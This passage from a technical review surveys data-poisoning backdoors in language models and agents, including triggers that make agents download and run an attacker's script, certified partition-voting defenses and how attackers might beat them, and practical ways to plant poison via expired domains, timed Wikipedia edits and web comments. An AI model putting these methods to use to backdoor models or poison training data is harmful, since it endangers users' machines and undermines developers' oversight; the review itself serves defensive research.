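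*SilentCall* is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiments, because its clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Its attacker is also the publisher of the model, who controls the whole training set and can easily meet a threshold of 750.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so Souly and colleagues tested how later training affects a backdoor, though only in simplified form.

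Pretraining Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the German backdoor. The backdoor decayed faster with some arrangements of the poison than with others, even though all of them had produced nearly perfect success at first. In the Llama experiments, the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with clean data. After about 100,000 clean samples, the success rate was close to zero.

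They also simulated the safety training that usually follows, with examples of German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. But these examples teach the model to answer in English, the opposite of what the backdoor teaches. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no data that contradict it so directly.

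Souly and colleagues review earlier work with mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. In one set of pretraining experiments, a gibberish backdoor survived, but most backdoors for harmful requests didn't. Souly and colleagues show that 250 documents can plant a simple behavior during pretraining. They state that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training, so the behavior may not remain in a finished product.

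### Backdoors in command-line agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the whole process with a more dangerous behavior. Their models became agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent wrote a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so this one memorized command gives lasting access to the user's machine.

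The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They used only clean data after that, starting with fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers. They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward them for completing terminal tasks correctly. They repeated the process with three random seeds for each model size.

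The experiments used two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would hide in something the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could come up in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training. The agents reacted almost equally often to paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and to new ones, which shows that they had learned the general pattern.

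The table gives the attack success rates at the end of training. To get them, the researchers ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. In the "any of 32" columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of its 32 answers contained the malicious command.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
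| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the larger figures because a deployed agent handles many requests and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker with many victims, but for one user making one request, the relevant figure is the single-try rate, which is under 2% for the rare string.

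The two measures together also show that the rare-string backdoor works fairly often on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts, far more than the observed 10.5%.

The clean training did not remove the backdoor. For the file path and the largest model, the "any of 32" rate was 30.2% after pretraining, rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, and ended at 92.7%. The rate was low at first because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. A hundred examples could suppress the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the difference probably comes from the content of the clean data. Ordinary terminal tasks teach the agent how to use commands but don't contradict what it has learned about the trigger.

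Ordinary testing would not have found the backdoor. On requests without a trigger, the fully trained agents wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of answers, and their scores on standard benchmarks matched those of unpoisoned models. The unpoisoned models never wrote the command.

### Whether a fixed count is enough for harder behaviors

In the main agent experiments, 0.1% of the data was 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as were used to plant the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text and the same amount of poison for every model size, so these runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters.

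The researchers tried smaller budgets, with one run for each setting. The table shows the results for the rare string, using the "any of 32" measure after all training was complete.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
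| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 2,500 documents, the largest model still ran the malicious command for 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger (1.4%), and in 0.07% of single tries. It never ran the command on the same prompts without the trigger, so the effect is real but small.

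The other rows don't fit either simple rule. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% on the three model sizes. Three runs with ten times as much poison, on a model the same size as the one that gave 20.8%, reached at most 9.4%. Chance differences between training runs seem to matter more here than a tenfold change in the budget. Even with the larger budget and the file path trigger, success rates in the three runs of the middle-sized model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

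For the file path, 250 documents failed at all three model sizes, and 2,500 failed at the two smaller ones. The researchers tested no budget between 2,500 and the full 500,000 documents, so the smallest budget that gives a success rate near 90% on the 4-billion-parameter model could lie almost anywhere in that range.

The results for 250 documents in the gibberish and malicious-command experiments aren't directly comparable, because the documents differed in length. Those in the malicious-command experiments, which tested agents, averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them held only an eighth as much poisoned text. A set of 2,500 held 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, yet its effect was barely detectable. The experiments also differed in behavior, trigger, later training and measure of success,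 so we can't say which of these differences made the attack harder.

The table below lists the budgets for the language-model backdoors. In the fine-tuning rows, a sample is one request with its answer, or one longer conversation.

| Behavior | Stage poisoned | Range of total or clean data | Budget that worked | Budget that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 100 documents |
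| Switch to German (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 50 to 90 samples | Not a fixed number |
| Answering "Sure" | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 10,000 samples | About 50 samples | Not a fixed number |
| Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 clean samples | About 1,000 samples in most runs | Fewer than 750 samples (success rate below 90%) |
| Malicious command after a file path (4 billion parameters) | Pretraining | 100 billion tokens | About 500,000 documents | 250 documents |

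More complex behaviors seem to need more poison, but the table can't establish this because no experiment planted several behaviors with the same model, data and training method. Souly and colleagues left open whether the required number of poisoned samples grows with complexity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the 250-document result makes a data-theft attack more plausible but doesn't prove that the same budget could plant one in a leading model.

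The effect of model size is also unsettled. In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable in every setting with 0.1% poison where the attack worked well, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. *ToxScreen* (2026), which planted several behaviors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, found no consistent pattern. A backdoor that switched off refusals worked well at 8 billion and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion and below. One that changed the tone of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. One that caused misclassification worked on almost every model, but not on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was also the model most vulnerable to losing its refusals. The agent experiments tested only three sizes from one model family, so they may make the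 effect of size look more consistent than it is.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor by teaching a model to associate the planted behavior with the trigger rather than with the task (continuing a list of numbers, for example). The explanation Clarke and colleagues propose for this effect also suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training data.

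They illustrate it with ridge regression, which fits a weight to each feature while penalizing large weights. A version with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Let $a$ be the weight on the task and $b$ the weight on the trigger. With $m$ poisoned examples, $n$ clean ones and a penalty $\lambda$, training minimizes

$$m(1-a-b)^2 + n a^2 + \lambda(a^2 + b^2),$$

and the weight on the trigger comes out as

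$$b = \frac{m}{m + \lambda + \dfrac{m\lambda}{n+\lambda}} .$$

For 250 poisoned examples and a penalty of 100, the trigger's weight is 0.42 with no clean data, 0.67 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.71 with 100,000. Beyond that, more clean data makes almost no difference, because $b$ approaches $m/(m+\lambda)$, which doesn't depend on $n$. With only 25 poisoned examples, the weight stays near 0.20 however much clean data there is. So the model has a soft threshold that depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

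If the poison has no trigger, the clean and poisoned examples are best fit by different values of the same weight $a$. The solution is $m/(m+n+\lambda)$, which is close to the poisoned share when the dataset is large. This fits the finding of Halder and colleagues that general damage depends on the poisoned share, though real language models are more complicated. In the two-weight model, the damage grows with the square of the share. Halder and colleagues prove that this is typical whenever the training loss changes smoothly with the poison, but in their language models the exponent was not a whole number.

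This argument depends on the penalty $\lambda$ staying fixed as the dataset grows. If $\lambda$ grew in proportion to the dataset, the trigger's weight would depend on the poisoned share. Language-model training has no single setting that corresponds to $\lambda$, but a low learning rate similarly makes it harder for a few examples to change the model. This effect would fit the rise from 20 to 90 poisoned samples on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

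Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. They added a white corner patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The rest of the training set contained other digits with correct labels. The patch made the classifier label 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this share rose to 60.5%.

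Clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen the backdoor. In the experiments with number lists, unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor. Most web text is unrelated to any particular poisoned document, so the effect is no reason to expect a larger web crawl to strengthen a pretraining backdoor.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in a chosen direction and gives those samples the other class's label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the required distance grows like $\pi^{-1/2}$ as the poisoned fraction shrinks. If it can also learn a curved feature that detects the trigger, the distance grows only like $\pi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poisoned fraction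 by a factor of 100 then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker had the same advantage against neural networks that learn their own features.

Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with the constant-count finding, but it doesn't explain a constant count. In the gibberish experiments, the dataset grew twentyfold between the smallest and largest models. If the number of poisoned samples stayed fixed over that range, the theory implies that the trigger would have to become about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times for a simpler model. Learning features therefore reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it can't predict a minimum number of samples.

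### What a successful attack bounds

Attack papers report success rates averaged over many inputs, whereas the minimum budget $r^{*}$ is defined for a single input. If 300 poisoned images give a success rate of 50%, then $r^{*}$ is at most 300 for the half of the triggered images whose classification changed. The experiment gives no upper bound on $r^{*}$ for the other half.

A better attack can need fewer poisoned documents, sometimes far fewer. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoned document, each with a budget of 500,000. One kind imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger, and the other stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. For the file path and the largest model, the imitation conversations succeeded 3.2% of the time and the prose 92.7%. Someone who had tried only the conversations could have concluded that 500,000 documents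 were far too few.

In image classification, *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) argues that earlier attacks used far more poison than necessary because they placed it among typical images of a class instead of near the boundary between classes. Its attack reaches a success rate of at least 90% with few poisoned samples. The published budgets are therefore the smallest found so far, and a better attack could lower them.

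None of these numbers carries over to a model with a certified defense. Suppose a developer splits the training text into 50 partitions, trains a base model on each, and has the models vote. If each base model needed 250 poisoned documents, as the undefended models of every size did, and all of them otherwise gave the right answer, an attacker would need 26 × 250 = 6,500 documents to control a majority. This estimate assumes that a base model trained on a fiftieth of the text is about as hard to poison as a model trained on all of it. The constant-count finding suggests as much, but the smallest dataset in those experiments had 6 billion tokens, and a base model trained on much less data might take fewer documents to poison. In either case, the ensemble's certificate could cover at most 25 documents.

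## Attack experiments on models with a guarantee

Checking an estimate like the 6,500 documents above requires training an ensemble on poisoned data and seeing what it does, which few researchers have tried. The two most informative experiments, one on photographs and one on language models, used far more poison than the ensembles' guarantees cover.

### Backdoors in an ImageNet ensemble

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi trained voting ensembles on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They split the training set of 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes into between 3 and 16 partitions. With 16 partitions, no certificate can cover more than 8 poisoned samples, half the number of votes. The attacks were ordinary backdoors triggered by a black patch, sometimes only one pixel in size.

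With a large patch, 32 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 70.27% on a single model trained on all the data, and 22.51% on the ensemble of 16. With 128 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, the rate on the ensemble rose to 83.50%. The attack therefore needed fewer than four times as many poisoned images to reach the single model's 70% on the ensemble.

With the one-pixel trigger, by contrast, an attack using 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 67.36% of the time on the single model and 0.35% on the ensemble. A random guess among 1,000 classes would pick the attacker's class 0.1% of the time, so the backdoor had almost no effect on the ensemble, even at 160 times the largest budget a certificate could cover.

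Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to "poisoning overfitting". A base model trained on only a few poisoned images can memorize them without learning the pattern they share, so it classifies a new image with the trigger as it would any other image. With 16 partitions, each base model gets an average of 2 poisoned images if there are 32 in total, 8 if there are 128, and about 80 if there are 1,281. A large patch is conspicuous enough for a base model to learn from a handful of examples, but 80 examples were too few for a single pixel.

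This also supports measuring backdoor budgets as counts. On average, each partition had the same 0.1% share of one-pixel poison as the full training set, yet the attack worked on the full set and failed on the ensemble. The number of poisoned images per model had fallen sixteenfold. (The base models also had less clean data to learn from, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

A failed attack gives no upper bound on the minimum budget $r^{*}$, so the one-pixel result does not establish a looseness of more than 1,200. A certificate for a photograph with one blackened pixel has to cover every kind of poison, including near copies of that photograph with the wrong label. The patch attack does give an upper bound of 32, or 64 if each poisoned image replaced a clean one, for most of the triggered photographs that the ensemble put in the attacker's class after 32 poisoned images. These bounds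 are not very far above a ceiling of 8.

The defense also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 52.53% for the single model to 18.29% with 16 partitions, because each base model had only about 80 photographs per class. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so the ensemble can certify a correct prediction on fewer than one in five test images, even at a budget of 1. A developer who deployed it would give up about two thirds of the single model's correct answers to raise the budget the patch attack needs by a factor of less than four.

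An average can also hide which groups a defense harms most. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, 2022) measured how much several poisoning defenses worsened performance on particular sub-populations of the data. Many of the defenses improved robustness but reduced fairness. Partitioning could plausibly reduce fairness too. With 16 partitions, a group with 160 training examples has only about 10 in each, which may be too few for any base model to learn from, while a group with 16,000 still has about 1,000.

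### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker call an answer from an ensemble of language models stable if the attacker cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker cannot bring about a particular harmful output. In one of their examples, a user asks how to clean a surface. If poisoning can make the answer open with "To" instead of "You", the answer is not stable, but the change is harmless. The answer is still valid as long as the attacker cannot make it advise the user to mix bleach with ammonia.

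Suppose 20 base models vote on the first word of the reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 11 votes, "I" gets 6, "You" gets 3 and "Sure" gets none. If three votes move from "Sorry" to "I", then "I" wins by 9 to 8, so the first word is stable against only two changes. But a reply that starts with "I" is probably also a refusal, and the attacker wants one that starts with "Sure".

To make "Sure" win, the attacker should take votes from "Sorry" until "Sorry" is level with "I", and then from both. After six changes, the attacker can at best tie "Sure" with "Sorry" at 6 votes each. A seventh change gives "Sure" 7 votes, with at most 6 for any other word. If "Sure" loses ties, the vote withstands six changes, three times as many as the stability guarantee allows. The harmful word still needs far less than a majority, because its rivals split the remaining votes.

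In general, let the harmful token $t$ start with $n_t$ votes and every other token $c$ with $n_c$. The attacker needs the smallest number $m$ for which

$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max\big(0,\; n_c - (n_t + m - 1)\big) \;\le\; m .$$

After $m$ changes, the harmful token has $n_t + m$ votes, so every rival must have at most $n_t + m - 1$. The left side counts the votes the attacker must take from rivals to bring them down to that limit. As in the proofs for images, each poisoned sample changes one vote.

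For longer outputs, Ghitu and Wicker compute a radius at each position and take the smallest. Generation is slow because the ensemble has to finish voting on one token before any base model can start on the next. They also tried voting on five-token phrases. The radii were similar at the start of an answer and larger later on, because the base models tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "I can't help you with that", so a strong certificate can reflect repetitive output.

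### Certificates for tool calls and preference data

The largest certificates come from models that call software tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100 examples. For each partition, they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open chat model with about a billion parameters. They certified that an attacker could not replace the ensemble's tool call with any other valid one.

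The median radius was 249 out of a maximum of 250, so in at least half the test cases nearly all 500 base models agreed. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as resistance to changing 0.5% of the training set. However, they define the budget by symmetric difference, which counts replacing an example as two changes, so a radius of 249 covers 249 insertions but only 124 replacements.

The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time. This looks surprisingly good next to the CIFAR-10 results, where base models trained on 200 images each were right only 35% of the time. The difference probably arises because the chat model already chose the right tool in 40% of cases before fine-tuning, so the base models didn't have to learn the task from 100 examples alone. The guarantee doesn't cover the pretrained model, though. Ghitu and Wicker also compare the 67% only with that untuned model, not with one model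 fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by partitioning the data.

The radius also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. About a third of the tool calls were wrong, and some of those may have had large radii. The published figures show only that at least 17% of test cases had both the right tool and a radius of 249 or more. The true share is probably higher, since models tend to agree more on easy cases.

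Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough hardware would cut the time to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble almost six times as fast on one GPU, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained on human preferences. They took an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers, split it into 20 partitions, and trained copies of three open models. The table gives the share of test prompts for which they could certify the first token. The "any change" columns show stability under a plain vote and under the runoff rule of Rezaei and colleagues. The last two columns show validity, where the attacker tries to force the next token of a known harmful answer.

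| Model | Any change, plain vote, budget 5 | Budget 9 | Any change, runoff, budget 5 | Budget 9 | Harmful token, budget 5 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 45.5% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 9.6% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 22.5% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

With a plain vote, the stability certificate for nine changes, the largest certified budget, requires all 20 base models to agree. With the runoff, an attacker who makes one change can't alter roughly the first eight tokens of an answer, on average. At nine changes, that falls to about one token. Against a known harmful answer, the average certified length is 20 to 25 tokens at one change and 8 or 9 at nine.

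They report much better figures when one budget has to cover 100 prompts at once. The share of first tokens certified against the harmful choice at nine changes then rises to between 92.6% and 99.0%. Sharing the budget helped far less in their own stability results, which improved by under ten percentage points, and in the image experiments of Chen and colleagues, which improved by only a few. The printed formula also lets the attacker use only partitions whose models already vote for the harmful token, the reverse of what the accompanying proof describes. It seems unwise to rely on the figures until someone checks whether they were computed with the printed formula or the version in the proof.

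### Poisoning a tenth of the preference data

Ghitu and Wicker then attacked the preference-trained ensembles with a published method. They edited about 10% of the training comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen topic, such as Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They defined attack success as how much more often the attacked model mentioned the topic after the trigger than a model trained on clean data did.

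The full collection has roughly 160,000 comparisons, so a tenth of it is about 16,000, well over a thousand times the largest certified budget. The table compares one model trained on all the data with the ensemble of 20, with output randomness at the higher of two settings.

| Topic | OLMo-1B, single | OLMo-1B, ensemble | Gemma2-2B, single | Gemma2-2B, ensemble | Qwen1.5-4B, single | Qwen1.5-4B, ensemble |
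|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 15.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 37.1% | 3.0% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Tesla | 48.9% | 5.73% | 13.3% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 1.9% |

The ensemble did better in every case, including at the lower setting. Ghitu and Wicker had expected partition defenses to do much better against practical attackers than the worst case suggests, and at first sight the table supports this.

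It's less clear that the partitioning was responsible. The poison was spread over the whole dataset, so each partition held roughly 800 poisoned comparisons. The fine-tuning backdoors described earlier required between 50 and about 1,000 examples. Every base model may therefore have had enough poison to learn the behavior, and if all 20 learned it, a vote among them would offer no protection.

The success rates may be low because the base models trained for much less time than the single model. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal, so the single model got 5,000 steps and each base model got 250. For OLMo-1B, with 80 comparisons per step, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned comparisons, counting repeats, and each base model processed about 2,000. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 100 steps, which is 2% of the single model's training but 40%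 of a base model's. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that a backdoor can need several times as many poisoned examples when the learning rate is lower. Ghitu and Wicker don't report training a single model for 250 steps on one partition, which would have been a useful control.

The vote may also hide a backdoor that all the base models have learned weakly. Suppose each of the 20 models would write "Tesla" at a given point in the answer 30% of the time, independently of the others. More than half would do so together in under 2% of cases, so the ensemble would rarely mention Tesla even though every model was poisoned. Voting easily averages out this random variation, but an attacker can reduce the variation by making the poisoned answers more alike. If they all began with "Tesla", the base models' votes would fall on the same token.

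### Attackers who plan for the vote

Neither of these experiments used an attack designed to beat an ensemble. Wang and Feizi pasted plain black patches onto images and left attacks on the vote itself to future work. Ghitu and Wicker used a method that other researchers had built to test single models. Few published attacks target partition ensembles, and researchers who propose backdoor defenses of any kind seldom test them against an attacker who knows how the defense works.

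Two other studies support the same conclusion and have the same weakness. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) improves a backdoor attack on text classifiers in which every poisoned sample keeps its correct label. The improved attack needs only 20% as much poison as the baseline. Of the defenses the paper compares, its own variant of Deep Partition Aggregation works best, though it takes a lot of compute because it trains many models. The improved attack makes poison more efficient in general and does not specifically exploit how that defense counts its models' votes.

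Razmi, Lou and Xiong tested PATE, a privacy method in which many "teacher" models learn from separate parts of the data and vote on labels for a final "student" model. PATE was effective against backdoors, which they attribute to dividing the data among the teachers. PATE guarantees privacy but has no certified radius, so this is evidence about splitting and voting, not about how loose a certificate is.

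An attacker who planned for the vote could start by choosing which partitions to poison. In the ImageNet experiment, 128 patched images were spread over 16 partitions, so each base model got about eight. Poisoning only nine partitions, a majority, with eight images each might have had much the same effect with 72 images. Fewer might be enough, because an ensemble that is right only 18% of the time probably has badly split votes. The attacker's class could then win with five or six votes, which would take 40 to 48 images.

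The defender can make this harder by mixing a secret number into the hash, so that outsiders can no longer predict where the hash will place an image. The theorem still holds, and the attacker must again scatter poison at random.

Improving the poisoned images helps an attacker more than improving their placement. Testing the ImageNet ensemble with only the one-pixel trigger would have made the defense look nearly unbreakable. Geiping and colleagues showed how to craft poisoned images that push a network toward a chosen mistake, and an attacker could use that method against base models trained on small partitions. It isn't known how many such images it would take to corrupt a base model, but if one is enough, the certificate is exact.

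An attacker who can train a copy of the ensemble could also pick a target on which the vote is close. Changing the prediction for that target would take less poison than the average success rate suggests.

So the experiments support the claim that certified defenses do far better than their guarantees only for attackers who ignore the defense. Even these attackers needed no more than 128 images when they used the large patch.

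### The best possible label-flipping attack

For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues get around the shortage of good attacks by searching for the best possible attack on an ensemble. Their upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of flips nearly coincide, so a cleverer attacker could do little better. This makes their result the closest thing to a direct measurement of how loose the certificates are.

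The calculation starts with the number of flips needed to change each vote. Suppose five base models classify a photograph, four as "cat" and one as "dog", and that making the four "cat" models say "dog" would take 3, 8, 20 and 25 flips. The attacker has to change two of those votes. The standard proof assumes that one flip can change any vote, so the certified radius is 1. The smallest real attack takes 3 + 8 = 11 flips (if making a third class win doesn't take fewer), so the true radius is 10.

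With several classes and hundreds of base models, there are too many combinations to try one by one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that it is enough to find, for each rival class, the smallest attack that makes it overtake the original winner, ignoring all the other classes. If a third class ends up on top instead, the prediction has still changed, and the attacker has found an attack that is at least as small. This turns the search into a standard packing problem that a computer can solve quickly.

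The CIFAR-10 median with ten partitions was 219 flips, so an attacker who targeted six of the ten base models would need an average of about 37 flips or more for each. On MNIST with 12 partitions, the median was 356, while the standard guarantee has a ceiling of 6. In these cases the ensembles are far stronger than the standard guarantee implies, even against the strongest attacker the rules allow.

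The advantage shrinks as the number of partitions grows. With 1,200 partitions on MNIST, the same kind of ensemble had a median of 82. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the same pattern with smoothed linear classifiers and with neural networks of ordinary width. For the neural networks, they used the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues to calculate how much poisoning each vote can withstand. Accounting for each vote's robustness also enlarged these certificates when the number of partitions was small or moderate.

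If insertions behave similarly, the certificates should be loosest where each base model learns from a lot of data. In the preference experiment, each base model had about 8,000 comparisons, so the ensemble can probably withstand far more than the certified maximum of 9. In the tool-calling experiment, each base model had only 100 examples, so one well-made example could have a large effect. The radius of 249 may therefore be much closer to the true minimum, although Ghitu and Wicker did not attack that ensemble.

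## How much poisoned data an attacker can place

Whether a certified radius of 9 or 249 is large enough depends on who can write to the training data. For datasets collected from the open web, researchers have estimated how much data an outsider could change and what it would cost. The estimated amounts are far larger than any certified radius in the previous sections.

### Buying expired web domains

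Maintainers of large captioned-image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the list stays fixed but the images can change. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve new images to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

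They checked which domains had expired and were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
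| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |

The COYO figure dates from the day of its release. Collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year, and some domains had already expired.

This kind of attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

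They also tested whether such images would do any harm by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M. They left the captions unchanged because a buyer controls only the images. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a model classify a chosen image as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks used about a fortieth of the images that $60 would buy.

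To certify a prediction against the $60 attacker, a defense would have to cover about 82,000 changes, two for each replaced image. Partition voting can cover at most half as many changes as it has partitions, so it would need at least 164,000 partitions. Each partition would hold about 2,500 images, while models of this kind normally train on millions.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use its official snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot process copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

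The snapshot process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They combined this with records of how quickly volunteers undo edits, and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would end up in the snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

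The Wikipedia estimate was not tested with real edits, and it ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making edits on a large scale. At the estimated 6.5% success rate for English Wikipedia, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,800 edits. That would be hard to do unnoticed from one account, but it takes far fewer edits than poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would.

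### What maintainers have changed

A maintainer can stop the domain attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes with any change to the file. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check hashes. But users have to turn the check on, and three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, came without hashes.

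Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A developer who rejected every mismatch would lose more than 60% of the images still online.

Carlini and colleagues proposed snapshotting Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. On the English edition, waiting a day would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually undo, while waiting five minutes would catch 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

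### Comments that survive a web crawl

An attacker can also post comments, which requires neither control of a domain nor a well-timed edit. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates what share of planted comments would reach a language model's training data. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in their copies of the pages with planted ones, then ran the pages through the processing steps used to build an open training dataset.

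The planted comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time. Rule-based filters then kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying these rates gives the 0.13% of crawled pages mentioned at the start. Whether a page passed the filters depended mostly on the rest of the page, not the comment, since pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often. Repeatedly rewriting the comments with a language model to get them past the filters didn't help significantly.

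An attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach 0.13%, and only about 23% of those pages accept comments without an account. But an attacker needs far less than 0.13%. The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

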